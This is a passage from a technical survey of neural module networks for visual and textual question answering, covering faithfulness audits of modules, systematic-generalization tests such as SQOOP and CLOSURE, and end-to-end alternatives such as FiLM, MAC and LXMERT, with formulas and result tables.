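Their remedy was to give LXMERT only a module's own words when computing its vectors. With only "llamas" as input, `find` selected the right boxes. Average recall rose from 0.39 to 0.51, but precision fell from 0.37 to 0.29 and accuracy fell by 2.3 points. LXMERT normally processes whole sentences, so isolated words may suit it less well.

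The second remedy directly supervises `find` and `filter` before training on NLVR2. It uses questions from GQA, such as "Are there any red cars?", and the labelled objects in their photographs. A detector box is a positive example if its overlap with a correct object exceeds 0.75 and a negative one if the overlap is below 0.25. This pretraining raised F1 from 0.28 to 0.36 without lowering accuracy.

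Together the remedies raised F1 by 0.19, more than the sum of their separate gains of 0.05 and 0.08. Pretraining may have taught `find` to recognize the objects that nouns name, and the isolated words may have kept later training from making it search for whole phrases. The difference from layer-count is statistically significant (*p* < 0.001).

Subramanian and colleagues describe the loss in accuracy as minimal. The best network is 3 points behind LXMERT on a task where guessing scores 50%, so it loses about a seventh of LXMERT's lead over guessing. That loss seems acceptable if someone needs to inspect the steps, but an F1 of 0.47 is only about half the upper bound.

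### When a module is missing

The team tested another cause of unfaithful modules on text. DROP is a dataset of questions about paragraphs, many of them summaries of American football games. Its modules spread probabilities over the words of the passage instead of over boxes. For 215 questions, Subramanian and colleagues marked the spans of text that each module should select. They then scored each module by

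−Σᵢ log(probability on correct span *i*)

so a lower score is better.

The program for finding the longest touchdown is `find-max-num(find[touchdown])`. Without `find-max-num`, `find[touchdown]` has to pick the longest touchdown by itself to give the right answer. When the researchers removed the modules for sorting and comparing, the faithfulness score worsened from 6.5 to 8.4. In one passage, a `find` step that should have selected every touchdown run missed a 2-yard run.

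Adding the wrong module can also make a network less faithful. `extract-answer` takes the answer straight from the passage, bypassing the other steps. In networks trained without programs, removing it improved the faithfulness score (lower is better) from 9.5 to 6.9, but the answer score fell from 63.5 to 60.8. Training the number and date modules on automatically generated labels improved both scores in networks trained with programs. Faithfulness went from 11.2 to 6.5, and the answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7.

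Ben Bogin worked on both the audit and *Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering* (2020), which reports a similar takeover on CLEVR's images. Its system has separate modules for intersection and union and a general module for everything visual. Removing the intersection and union modules lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.9%, because the general module did their work instead, but it made the steps harder to interpret.

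### Do faithful modules generalize better?

More faithful networks did no better than less faithful ones on new combinations of steps in NLVR2, even though a module that does only its own job should work in any program. Subramanian and colleagues tested this by holding back certain programs from training: those with more than seven modules in one experiment, those with two or more filters in another, and those that combine `filter` with `with-relation` in a third. The least faithful network, layer-count, tended to do best on the new programs.

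The result on DROP was the opposite. A network trained on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested on questions about minimums and "less than", had an answer score of 32.3. Additional training on the outputs of individual modules raised the score to 78.3.

A fault reported in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2021) probably explains much of this difference. In questions about the longest field goal, `find[field goal]` often selected only the longest one instead of all of them, which made its output useless for finding the shortest. On NLVR2, by contrast, layer-count could use LXMERT's features whatever the program. The NLVR2 experiments also included no network with reliably faithful modules, so they can't show how well such a network would generalize.

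Gupta and colleagues corrected the fault without labelling any module outputs. "What was the shortest field goal?" and "How many field goals were scored?" both contain `find[field goal]`, so they added a penalty whenever the two `find` steps selected different parts of the same passage. They also generated extra questions, such as "What were the field goals?", to link several questions. The extra questions did not need answers, because training only used them to make the outputs of the shared step agree.

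An experiment with longest, shortest and counting questions shows why the choice of pairs matters.

| Questions whose `find` steps had to agree | Answer score on counting | Faithfulness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 110.4 |
| Longest and counting | 43.0 | 99.2 |
| Longest, shortest and counting | 58.8 | 25.9 |

With only the first two kinds of question, `find` could satisfy the penalty by selecting the longest field goal every time. Adding questions about the shortest made that shortcut fail. On the full selection of DROP questions, the method improved the faithfulness score from 46.3 to 13.0 (lower is better) and the answer score from 70.3 to 73.5. The 2020 scores aren't directly comparable with these because the two studies trained on different questions.

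The method also helped with new forms of program. When the network received correct programs, its score rose from 59.7 to 71.5 on questions that filter events and then pick the largest or smallest, and from 42.1 to 54.7 on new kinds of arithmetic. Faithfulness and generalization improved together, very likely because a `find` step that selects every field goal can be reused in more programs than one that selects only the longest.

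### Weak detectors and swapped jobs

The F1 score doesn't distinguish a module that fails to recognize its target from one that performs another module's step. `find[dogs]` averaged 0.71 in the error analysis, while `find` scored 0.29 for barbells, 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins. Safety pins are rare in NLVR2 and small in photographs, so poor recognition most likely explains the last score. If so, the displayed boxes correctly show that the network didn't find the pin. The display is more misleading when `find[llamas]` looks for eating llamas, because the module's name doesn't match its search.

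Part of the gain from pretraining on labelled boxes may therefore come from better recognition rather than from each module doing only its own step. One could test this by keeping the photographs and changing the rest of the sentence. A weak `find[dogs]` would miss the same dog in "All the dogs are black" and "There are two dogs", but one that was also filtering by colour would miss a white dog only in the first. The score also varies widely across nouns, so a reader could put some trust in this network's steps for dogs and almost none for safety pins. This variation shows why Jacovi and Goldberg wanted faithfulness graded for particular inputs.

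The box-matching rule also adds errors. A selected box that overlaps the right object by 0.45 counts as a mistake, and objects such as water and grass have no clear outline to draw. In the best network, `relocate` scored lowest, at 0.21; its correct boxes cover only 7% of the image on average. Subramanian and colleagues recalculated precision, counting a box against a module only if it had virtually no overlap with a correct box. F1 rose to 0.25 for layer-count and 0.62 for the best network. Pooling all the examples gave 0.11 for layer-count and 0.38 for the best network. The scores depend heavily on the method, but the best network stayed well ahead of layer-count under every method they tried.

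A good score also can't show that a selected box affected the answer. In sum-count, the box must affect it, because lowering its probability from 1 to 0 always reduces the count by 1. In layer-count, the number might stay the same, since the other boxes can still contribute information about the sentence and the scene. Erasing a correctly selected dog would test this, as with the cylinders in the TbD-net. Even in sum-count, the twenty boxes at 5% would add an object to the count without changing F1, because they fall below the threshold of 0.5.

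In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose a framework covering both kinds of evidence. They call an explanation faithful if a person could use it to reconstruct what each component does, within a chosen error. For `find[dogs]`, the explanation is the module's name, the reconstruction is a module that selects dogs, and the error is how far the real module's output differs from that. The audit measures this error on ordinary photographs. Measuring it on altered inputs would test whether the explanation also gets causes and effects right.

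Bogin's later system shows why both tests are needed. On CLEVR, the objects selected at its intermediate steps matched the correct ones with an average F1 of 95.9% for the phrases it split correctly. But the part that produces the answer can also receive representations of the whole question and image. *Latent Compositional Representations* acknowledges that the system can "fall back" on these when its steps don't represent the reasoning, and gives an example where the answer is right but the steps are uninterpretable.

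### Scheduled correct inputs, 2023

Supplying correct intermediate outputs during training seems a natural way to train modules to perform their intended steps. Aissa, Ferecatu and Crucianu (2023), in *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning*, did this for questions about photographs in GQA. At each step, the next module receives the correct output of the previous step with probability ε, and otherwise receives the network's predicted output. The value of ε starts high, so that modules can train on correct inputs while the outputs of earlier modules are still close to random, and falls as training continues. The method also penalizes modules whose outputs differ from the correct ones.

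Correct inputs alone gave 53.6% accuracy, the penalty alone 56.3%, and both together 63.2%. Correct inputs work poorly by themselves because they prevent errors in the final answer from training the earlier modules. When `filter` receives the correct boxes, for example, `find` learns only if it has a target of its own.

Aissa and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the answers and judged the intermediate steps from example pictures. Their network also uses LXMERT's vectors for the whole question, the kind of input that led to the error in `find[llamas]`. Accuracy fell from 63.2% to 51.1% when they replaced these vectors with separately computed image features and word vectors without context, which was a strong reason to keep LXMERT's vectors.

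One example from Aissa and colleagues suggests a fault that a score would have caught. The first step selects a skateboard, and the second should keep it only if it is white. The skateboard isn't white, so the attention moves to a white building. A filter should have returned nothing, though the paper presents this as a traceable decision. At least some of the attention modules end in a softmax, which can't produce an empty selection.

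Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) cite the audit's central finding in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* when they argue that each module is a black box with "little guarantee that it operates as intended". *Visual Set Program Synthesizer* (2026) also calls the way neural modules combine opaque, and proposes formal programs instead. *Fact* (2024) claims that when the answer is correct, a program's execution trace guarantees faithful reasoning. The trace records what each step returned, but a correct answer doesn't guarantee that a step called `find[dogs]` returned the dogs.

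## Tests on new combinations: SQOOP and CLOSURE, 2019

Researchers can test whether a module matches its name without labelling any of its outputs. A module that really finds dogs should work in every program that calls it, including programs absent from training. If a network receives a correct program for a new kind of question and still answers wrongly, at least one of its modules doesn't always do what its name describes.

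*Systematic generalization* means giving correct answers on new combinations of familiar words, objects or operations. Dzmitry Bahdanau led two studies that measured it in module networks and competing end-to-end models. SQOOP tests new pairings of familiar letters, and CLOSURE tests familiar phrases in new kinds of sentence.

### New pairs of letters

Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, built the SQOOP dataset from small images that each contain five letters or digits in random places. Each question asks whether one character is left of, right of, above or below another. With 36 characters and four relations, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 questions. When the answer to "Is A left of B?" is "no", the image still contains both characters, plus another to the right of A and another to the left of B. A system therefore has to locate both A and B.

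In the hardest version, the training questions pair each first character with only one partner. This gives 144 training questions, and the test uses the other 4,896. Easier versions allow 2, 4, 8 or 18 partners, and a control version allows all 35. Each training set has about a million examples, so a version with fewer partners has more pictures per question.

The module networks use one module for each word of the question, connected in one of two shapes:

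tree: `left-of(find[A](image), find[B](image))`

chain: `left-of(find[B](find[A](image)))`

The tree network was almost perfect in every version. The chain network scored barely above chance with one partner and still failed with 18 partners, although it learned the task easily when training covered every pair. Five chain networks trained in the same way showed little agreement in their answers about new pairs.

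A likely reason is that `find[B]` always receives the image in the tree, but receives the output of another `find` module in the chain. With one partner per first character, `find[B]` was trained on the output of only one such module on average. Giving every module in the chain direct access to the image features raised the chain's accuracy to about that of the end-to-end networks.

Among those networks, MAC scored 86.3% with one partner, 90.8% with two and 99.5% with 18. FiLM, which uses the question to rescale and shift image features, scored 65.3% with one partner. Both exceeded 99% when training covered all the pairs, but two simpler networks never learned the task. MAC's scores are averages, and individual runs differed widely. In 3 of 15 runs with one partner, it reached about 99.5%, and in those runs one of its units attended mainly to the first character's word and another mainly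 to the second's.

The tree doesn't guarantee success either. D'Amario and colleagues repeated the test with pictures that contained only the two characters in the question, so each character always appeared beside the same partner in training. Accuracy with the tree fell from 99.8% to 84% for modules that share weights, and from 99.96% to 88.5% for modules with separate weights. In training, `find[A]` could work by highlighting anything that isn't B, which would fail when A appeared beside a different character.

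### Learning the shape and the words

Bahdanau and colleagues had chosen the tree themselves. To test whether training would find it, they built a network that runs both shapes and averages their answers, weighted by a learned probability for the tree. They started this probability at 10%, 50% or 90% and trained five networks for each setting. The table gives accuracy on new pairs, with the final probability of the tree in parentheses. They took the design of the residual modules from Johnson and colleagues and adapted the `Find` modules from End-to-End Module Networks.

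| Partners, module design | Start at 10% | Start at 50% | Start at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, residual | 68.1% (0.08) | 98.4% (0.56) | 99.8% (0.96) |
| 1, `Find` | 52.5% (0.00) | 99.2% (0.94) | 99.6% (1.00) |
| 18, residual | 96.0% (0.59) | 99.8% (0.99) | 99.9% (1.00) |
| 18, `Find` | 94.9% (0.02) | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.9% (1.00) |

Of the networks that started at 10%, only three found the tree, all among the five residual networks with 18 partners. Bahdanau and colleagues point out that even 10% is a lucky start, because a more complex task would have far more possible programs. With one partner, residual networks that started at 50% did not settle on either shape, probably because either shape can fit such a small set of training questions. Training then does little to favor the tree, even though new pairs require it.

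Those undecided networks still scored 98.4%. When the researchers ran each shape separately, the tree was right about 99% of the time and the chain about 60%. Suppose the tree gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 and the chain gives it 0.40. With weights of 0.56 on the tree and 0.44 on the chain, the weighted average is 0.56 × 0.99 + 0.44 × 0.40 ≈ 0.73, so the network answers "yes" even though the chain, which generalizes badly, has almost half the weight.

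A second experiment kept the tree fixed and let each module learn its own blend of the question's words, as in End-to-End Module Networks. Average accuracy was 72.8% with one partner, 97.2% with two and 99.8% with 18. With two partners, nine of the ten runs were almost perfect and the other had an error rate of 26%.

To measure whether the two `find` modules attended to different characters, the researchers defined

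κ = min over *w* of max over *j* of α(*j*, *w*) / (1 − α(*j*, *R*))

where *w* is one of the two character words, *j* is one of the two `find` modules, α is the attention a module pays to a word, and *R* is the relation word. If each module attends to a different character, κ is 1, and if both ignore the same character, it is 0. With one partner, good generalization went with a high κ. But with two partners, many networks generalized well with κ at about 0.6, which means that at least one character's word never got more than about 60% of any module's attention to the two characters.

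### Familiar phrases in new sentences

CLEVR's questions often identify an object by a property it shares with another, as in "the cube that is the same size as the ball", but they use such phrases only in certain places. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) puts them where CLEVR normally has a phrase about position, such as "left of the ball". This produced seven families of 3,600 test questions each, all about ordinary CLEVR images.

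One family asks how many objects fit either of two descriptions, such as "cubes or cylinders that are the same size as the red object". The program for this example is

`count(union(filter_shape[cube](scene), filter_shape[cylinder](same_size(unique(filter_color[red](scene))))))`

CLEVR's programs use all of these functions, but never `same_size` inside `union`. The table gives accuracy in percent for systems trained only on CLEVR. The last two columns show Johnson and colleagues' modules, first with programs from a trained generator and then with the correct programs.

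| New use of "same … as" | FiLM | MAC | NS-VQA | Modules, predicted programs | Modules, correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching an object found by position | 93.4 | 99.0 | 98.3 | 95.6 | 98.1 |
| Position relative to a matched object | 62.0 | 76.8 | 97.3 | 79.8 | 79.3 |
| In a comparison | 66.2 | 65.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 | 90.7 |
| In a comparison, with a position | 65.8 | 66.2 | 95.4 | 89.8 | 91.2 |
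| With "and" | 41.4 | 63.7 | 33.3 | 37.6 | 64.9 |
| With "or" | 34.4 | 75.2 | 69.5 | 34.1 | 44.8 |
| With "or" and a position | 35.2 | 70.4 | 50.4 | 25.5 | 47.9 |

On the most similar CLEVR questions, all of these systems scored at least 91%, except FiLM, which scored 75% in the last family. The answers to the "or" questions are 1, 2 and 3 in equal numbers, so guessing would score about 33%.

NS-VQA's errors all came from its program generator, the only part trained in this study. Its scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 28 points on the first "or" family, although every run scored 100% on CLEVR.

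The errors in the last column are harder for a reader to catch than a wrong program, because the program shown is correct. Supplying correct programs raised accuracy on the "and" questions from 37.6% to 64.9%, so the program generator caused many of the errors there. It made no difference in the second family, so the modules were at fault. The same module design had generalized almost perfectly on SQOOP, and Bahdanau and colleagues did not determine why the results differed. One difference is that every SQOOP question has the same program shape, while CLOSURE connects modules in ways that never occurred in training.

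NS-VQA corrected its errors after training on 36 questions from each family with their correct programs, and then answered every test question correctly. Given answers but no programs, it still reached at least 99.5% in six families but only 51.2% on "and", because its search never tried the correct program. MAC, which doesn't need programs, reached 93% on "and" with the same examples but only about 81% on the first comparison family.

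### A smaller message between modules

Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that Johnson and colleagues' modules passed too much information to one another. When a module receives a full feature map, it can come to depend on details that only its usual neighbours supply. They therefore designed Vector-NMN, in which each module passes on a single vector. The module's name and the vectors it receives determine how it scales and shifts the image features, and it then keeps only the largest value of each channel:

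*o*꜀ = max over positions *k* of *h*꜀(*k*)

where *h*꜀(*k*) is channel *c* at position *k*. The message shrinks from 25,088 numbers to 128.

Given correct programs, Vector-NMN scored over 98% on the first four families, 86.3% on "and", and 91.5% and 88.6% on the two "or" families. These scores are close to its accuracy on similar CLEVR questions, except on "and". Vector-NMN also gives every module the image features and shares filters between modules, but two control networks with these changes and no pooling did worse, so taking the maximum seems essential. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* suggests also testing networks that pass other small messages, such as TbD-nets, to separate the effect of message size from the rest of the design.

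The remedy makes the modules more reusable but no easier to inspect. Taking the maximum discards the positions, so a person can't lay the output of `filter_shape[cylinder]` over the picture to see what the module selected.

### How finely to divide the work

A network can have one module for every operation, one for each group of related operations, or one for everything. D'Amario and colleagues compared these choices on pictures of handwritten digits that varied in colour, brightness and size. They trained the networks on some of the 450 possible combinations and tested them on others, always with correct programs. Every version scored nearly 100% on familiar combinations. On new ones, networks with one module per group did best, sometimes by about 15 points, and those with a single shared set of modules did worst. Ten times as much training data didn't help when it covered the same combinations.

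On CoGenT, giving each group its own image encoder raised Vector-NMN's accuracy from 73.2% to 77.3%. On CLOSURE, the same change lowered accuracy in all seven families; on the first "or" family, for example, it fell from 91.5% to 70.3%. CoGenT changes the objects but keeps the same kinds of program, whereas CLOSURE changes the programs. D'Amario and colleagues suggest that a network with more separate parts can be assembled in more ways, so a new program is more likely to need an arrangement the network wasn't trained on.

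*Transformer Module Networks for Systematic Generalization in Visual Question Answering* (Yamada, D'Amario and colleagues, 2022) tested the division of labour more directly. It built modules from transformer layers and gave them CLOSURE's correct programs. With a separate module for each of 26 operations, the network scored 90.9%. With 12 modules that each handled a group of similar operations, it scored 93.7%, and when the operations were grouped at random instead, it scored 93.0%. When the choice of module depended only on a step's place in the program, the score fell to 68.4%. Each operation needs to go to the same module every time, but that module can evidently handle unrelated operations too.

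### When training makes modules specialize

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) studied this question mathematically in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*. In their simplified task, each object has a unique label and features it shares with other objects, such as size, shape and colour. The network must predict outputs of both types. It could predict the shared outputs from either the shared features or the unique labels, but only the first method would work for new objects. With three two-valued features, there are eight objects. In 91% of cases, four examples chosen at random are enough to learn the shared outputs from the shared features, whereas learning them from the labels takes all eight.

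For a linear network, which only multiplies its input by matrices, the learned mapping has four blocks:

shared outputs = *A* · shared inputs + *B* · unique inputs

unique outputs = *C* · shared inputs + *D* · unique inputs

Jarvis and colleagues call the mapping systematic only if *B* and *C* are zero. They show that ordinary training of an undivided network never achieves this, because the four blocks grow together. Separate modules for the two types of output remove *C* but leave *B*. Modules remove both only if they also receive separate inputs, and one unique feature in the wrong module's input is enough to prevent this.

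Their example for CLEVR-like data is a module for "red" trained on many pictures of Ferraris. It may learn to detect car parts instead of the color, and so fail to find a red ball. A module specializes reliably only if the relationship it should learn is the only consistent one in its training data. Jarvis and colleagues say that module networks fully divide their inputs and outputs, but in Johnson and colleagues' system and the TbD-net, all modules use the same image features.

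Later layers can also do a module's computation. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) notes that modules could in principle pass their inputs on unchanged, leaving the computation to later layers. In its experiments, the modules mostly learned the right functions, up to a scale factor. When the modules were shallow, later layers did part of the computation, and this happened more often as the researchers made those later layers deeper. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024) warns that a modular architecture may not be enough for generalization, and proposes a learning rule to match modules to the parts of a task.

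### From new combinations to a module's name

The argument from failure has two premises:

1. If every module does what its name describes on any input it receives, a correct program gives the correct answer.
2. On a new combination, a network with a correct program gives a wrong answer.

It follows that at least one module didn't do what its name describes. Johnson and colleagues' modules meet the second premise by answering more than half of CLOSURE's "or" questions incorrectly. They also miss 6–7% of similar CLEVR questions, so some of these errors would have occurred anyway, but the new combination caused most of them.

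The argument doesn't show which module is faulty. Perhaps `filter_shape[cylinder]` selects the right objects but encodes them in a form that `union` can't use after `same_size`. Someone who inspected only the cylinder module might then find nothing wrong.

The tree's success on SQOOP shows that modules make systematic generalization possible. But modules alone are not enough, because the chain had the same kinds of module and failed, and the tree did worse when the training pictures were less varied.

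Success on new combinations, however, doesn't prove that modules are faithful. In a hypothetical SQOOP network, every `find` module outputs mirrored positions, and `left-of` and `right-of` have learned to account for the mirroring. The picture has five columns, with A in column 1 and B in column 4.

| Step | Ordinary modules | Mirrored modules |
|---|---|---|
| `find[A]` | column 1 | column 5 |
| `find[B]` | column 4 | column 2 |
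| `left-of` | 1 is less than 4: "yes" | 5 is greater than 2: "yes" |

The mirrored network answers all 5,040 questions correctly, even though both of its `find` steps point to the wrong place. Convolutional modules are unlikely to learn this exact flip, but any encoding shared by all the modules would also pass the test.

On SQOOP, some networks generalized well even though their `find` modules blended the words for both characters, and others did so without converging on one of two programs. In the audit on photographs, the least faithful network tended to generalize best. MAC succeeded in three runs although it has no named modules.

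Success does rule out some faults, since a `find[A]` module that works only with the module it was paired with in training would fail on SQOOP's new pairs. But a test's range limits what success shows, and *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* notes that CLOSURE's questions are never more complex than CLEVR's.

A researcher has to change an intermediate step to expose the mirrored modules. If they replaced the output of `find[A]` with A's true position, column 1, the ordinary network would still answer "yes", but the mirrored one would compare column 1 with column 2 and answer "no".

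## End-to-end networks and why they displaced programs

When Johnson and colleagues published their modules in 2017, results on CLEVR seemed to favour programs. Their system, which learned from correct programs, scored far higher than the best network without named steps. By March 2018, three end-to-end networks trained only on questions and answers had scored between 95.5% and 98.9%. Two of them, FiLM and MAC, beat Johnson and colleagues' system.

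### Relation Networks

Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, argued that standard networks struggled with CLEVR because so many of its questions are about relations between objects. Their Relation Network compares every region of the picture with every other:

answer = *f*(Σᵢⱼ *g*(*o*ᵢ, *o*ⱼ, *q*))

Here *o*ᵢ is the feature vector of region *i* with its position attached, *q* is an LSTM's summary of the question, and *f* and *g* are small neural networks. For "Is the cube the same color as the cylinder?", *g* could learn to respond strongly when one region shows the cube, the other shows the cylinder and the colours match. The same *g* handles every pair, so the network has to learn each comparison only once. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of regions, since an 8 by 8 grid has 4,096 ordered pairs and a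 14 by 14 grid has 38,416.

The Relation Network scored 95.5% on CLEVR. Santoro and colleagues write that it "greatly outperforms" Johnson and colleagues' system trained without programs, and even the versions trained with 9,000 or 18,000. It leads the 18,000-program version by only 0.1 points, but it needed no programs.

A second dataset, Sort-of-CLEVR, separates questions about one object from questions about relations, such as which object is closest to the green one. A network with the pairwise comparison scored above 94% on both kinds, while one with ordinary layers instead scored only 63% on relations. Some built-in structure therefore still helped, but it doesn't let a reader follow how the network reached its answer, because the network adds thousands of comparisons together first.

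### FiLM

Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, did without even the pairwise comparison. In their network, the question affects the processing of the image only by rescaling and shifting its features:

FiLM(*F*꜀) = *γ*꜀*F*꜀ + *β*꜀

*F*꜀ is channel *c* of the feature map, and a recurrent network computes *γ*꜀ and *β*꜀ from the question. Suppose one channel has a value of 0.9 on red objects and 0.1 on everything else. For a question about red things, *γ* = 2 and *β* = −1 would turn these values into 0.8 and −0.8, and the ReLU that follows would set the −0.8 to zero. For a question in which colour doesn't matter, setting *γ* and *β* to zero would switch the channel off.

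FiLM scored 97.7% with features from a pretrained image network and 97.6% from raw pixels. It applies the formula in each of four blocks, but Perez and colleagues found that applying it only in the first block still gave 97.3% accuracy on the validation set, about the same as the full network. The network can therefore answer questions with long programs even when the question affects it only once, near the start.

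In another test, they removed the position labels and every operation that moves information between regions. The network then had to process each region separately until it pooled its features at the end, yet it still scored 95.3%. The pretrained features must already describe much of each region's surroundings and position. Features inside a TbD-net's mask could likewise carry information from outside it.

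FiLM developed something like a division into operations without using programs. Perez and colleagues plotted the values of *γ* and *β* for 3,000 questions in a six-block version. In the first block, questions that ask for a colour lay close to questions that compare two colours. In the last block, questions that compare shape, size or material lay close together. The plots show that the network treats related questions alike, but they don't provide steps that a reader could check for a particular answer.

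### MAC

Hudson and Manning (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, kept the idea of reasoning in steps and dropped the program. Their network, MAC, runs the same cell 12 times. At step *i*, the cell computes

control: *c*ᵢ = Σₛ *a*ᵢₛ*w*ₛ

read: *r*ᵢ = Σₖ *v*ᵢₖ*x*ₖ

write: *m*ᵢ = *W*[*r*ᵢ ; *m*ᵢ₋₁] + *b*

The control *c*ᵢ is a blend of the question's word vectors *w*ₛ and determines what the step is about. The cell uses *c*ᵢ and the previous memory *m*ᵢ₋₁ to compute the weights *v*ᵢₖ on the image regions *x*ₖ, then combines what it reads from those regions with *m*ᵢ₋₁. In one published example, a three-step network attends first to a tiny blue block, then to the cyan sphere in front of it, and then to the purple cylinder that the question is about.

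MAC scored 98.9% on CLEVR. It shows which words and image regions it attends to at every step, and Hudson and Manning call this transparent, but their evidence consists of sample pictures. The memory that connects the steps is a vector of 512 unlabelled numbers. The final classifier also receives a summary of the whole question, which can bypass the steps, as in the 2016 module networks. Without that summary, accuracy fell only to 97.8%, so on CLEVR the memory carries most of the information needed to answer.

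The word vectors also carry context from the rest of the question. Without this context, MAC scored 98.3% when trained on all of CLEVR, but when it was trained on a tenth of the data, its score fell from 84.5% to 61.4%. In a later audit, Subramanian and colleagues also found that removing the context reduced accuracy somewhat, though it made the steps easier to read.

Hudson and Manning present MAC's single, reusable cell as an alternative to specialized modules. Giving each of the 12 steps its own weights lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 97.8%, but those weights depended on a step's position, so the result doesn't test modules that specialize by operation. The setup resembles the worst arrangement in Yamada and colleagues' experiments, where a step's position in the program determined which module ran.

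### What each system needed on CLEVR

The next table lists what each system used in training besides CLEVR's images, questions and answers. It leaves out image features pretrained on photographs, which most of the systems used.

| System | Accuracy | Additional training information |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-End Module Networks | 83.7% | correct programs |
| End-to-End Module Networks | 69.0% | none |
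| Johnson and colleagues | 95.4% | 18,000 programs |
| Johnson and colleagues | 96.9% | about 700,000 programs |
| Vedantam and colleagues | 95.5% | 1,000 questions with programs, and all programs without their questions |
| Stack network | 96.5% | correct programs |
| Stack network | 93.0% | none |
| TbD-net | 99.1% | about 700,000 programs |
| NS-VQA | 99.8% | 270 programs, and 4,000 images with labelled objects |
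| NS-CL | 99.2% | boxes around objects in 4,000 images, a list of concept words, and lessons ordered by program depth |
| Relation Network | 95.5% | none |
| FiLM | 97.7% | none |
| MAC | 98.9% | none |
| People | 92.6% | none |

Among the systems given no additional information, the three end-to-end networks did best. The program-based systems TbD-net, NS-VQA and NS-CL were all slightly more accurate than MAC, but the gain was no longer large enough to justify their extra annotation.

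NS-CL kept a clear lead when training data was scarce, but the size of that lead depends on how researchers reduce the data. Hudson and Manning report 85.5% for MAC's best version with a tenth of the questions, while Mao and colleagues report 67.3% for MAC with a tenth of the images. Hudson and Manning's network probably scored higher because it trained on many more scenes. CLEVR has ten questions per image, so a random tenth of the questions covers about 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% of the images.

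### GQA: generated questions about photographs

Results on CLEVR's small world left open whether programs would help more on photographs. In *GQA*, Hudson and Manning (2019) built a dataset to test multi-step questions about photographs. They started from 113,018 photographs with *scene graphs*, which list the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. People had annotated most of these graphs for an earlier dataset, Visual Genome. A question generator combined the graphs with 524 sentence patterns to produce over 22 million questions, each with a program. The program for "What color is the apple on the white table?" selects the table, keeps it if it is white, finds the apple on it and returns the apple's colour.

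To make guessing harder, Hudson and Manning removed questions with very common answers until the distribution was flatter, while keeping the answers in the same order of frequency. If most apples in the photographs are red, "red" stays the most common answer, but by a smaller margin. This left 1.7 million questions.

The same researchers designed a system for such photographs. Hudson and Manning (2019), in *Learning by Abstraction*, introduced the Neural State Machine, which predicts a scene graph from the picture and then moves its attention from object to object along the graph. The graph holds probabilities, such as how likely an object is to be red. A recurrent network turns the question into a series of instructions, each a blend of its words. At every step, the attention on object *s* becomes

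new *p*(*s*) = *r* · *R*(*s*) + (1 − *r*) · *S*(*s*)

where *S*(*s*) measures how well the object's own properties fit the instruction, *R*(*s*) measures how well it fits as the next object along a relation, and *r* is the degree to which the instruction is about a relation. Suppose the attention is on the white table and the instruction is mostly about "on". If the apple has *R* = 0.9 and *S* = 0.4, and *r* is 0.9, its new attention is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85.

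A reader can follow the attention over named objects, but the final classifier again receives a summary of the whole question. The system trained without GQA's programs, but it learned to predict the kind of scene graphs that GQA's questions come from, so it had an advantage like NS-VQA's on CLEVR.

The table gives scores on GQA's test questions. Consistency is a system's accuracy on questions whose answers follow from an answer it has already got right. For example, a system that correctly answers that an apple is red should answer "no" when asked whether the apple is green.

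| System | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Network with the question only | 41.1% | 68.7% |
| MAC | 54.1% | 81.6% |
| LXMERT | 60.3% | 92.8% |
| Neural State Machine | 63.2% | 93.3% |
| People | 89.3% | 98.4% |

In 2019, a system with an explicit graph was still ahead of LXMERT, the pretrained network. When Hudson and Manning removed all questions about food and animals from training, the graph-based system also outscored MAC on such questions, 40.2% to 31.1%, although its object detector had still been trained on those categories.

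Programs also remained in use at the top of the rankings. Among entries that combined several models, the winner scored 73.3% and had used GQA's programs in training. The Neural State Machine scored 67.3% and LXMERT 62.7%. But training on programs didn't guarantee a high score. Two single models that had also trained on them scored about 59%, below LXMERT.

### LXMERT and pretraining

*LXMERT* (2019) introduced a transformer that learns from pictures and sentences in general before it trains on a particular task. It receives a picture as a sequence of detected objects and a sentence as a sequence of words. *Interpretable Neural Computation for Real-World Compositional Visual Question Answering*, a 2020 paper that builds on LXMERT, describes its three parts. One encoder relates the objects to one another, a second does the same for the words, and a third connects objects with words. All three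 rely on attention, in which each object or word updates its vector with a weighted average of the others:

*h*′ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *V* *h*ⱼ

*V* is a learned matrix, and the weights *a*ᵢⱼ depend on how well items *i* and *j* match.

Pretraining consists largely of hiding some of the words and objects and having the network restore them from what is left. If the sentence is "A dog is sleeping on the sofa" and the last word is hidden, the network can restore it reliably only by finding what is under the dog in the picture. The network also learns to judge whether a sentence matches a picture, and it practises answering questions.

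This weakened the case for hand-designed steps because restoring "sofa" requires much the same abilities as `find[dog]` followed by `relate[on]`. The network can learn them for thousands of words without anyone defining an operation or writing a program. Researchers could then adapt the same network to another dataset with some further training, while a module network needed a suitable set of operations and a source of programs for each dataset.

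Later module networks came to depend on LXMERT themselves, including those that Subramanian and colleagues audited and the one that Aissa and colleagues built.

### Separating seeing from reasoning

A wrong answer about a photograph can come from misreading the picture or from faulty reasoning about it. Amizadeh, Palangi and colleagues (2020), in *Neuro-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, separated the two on GQA with a system whose reasoning has no trainable parts. It translates each program into first-order logic and calculates with probabilities. If *a*ᵢ is the probability that object *i* fits a description, the probability that at least one object fits is

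1 − Πᵢ(1 − *a*ᵢ)

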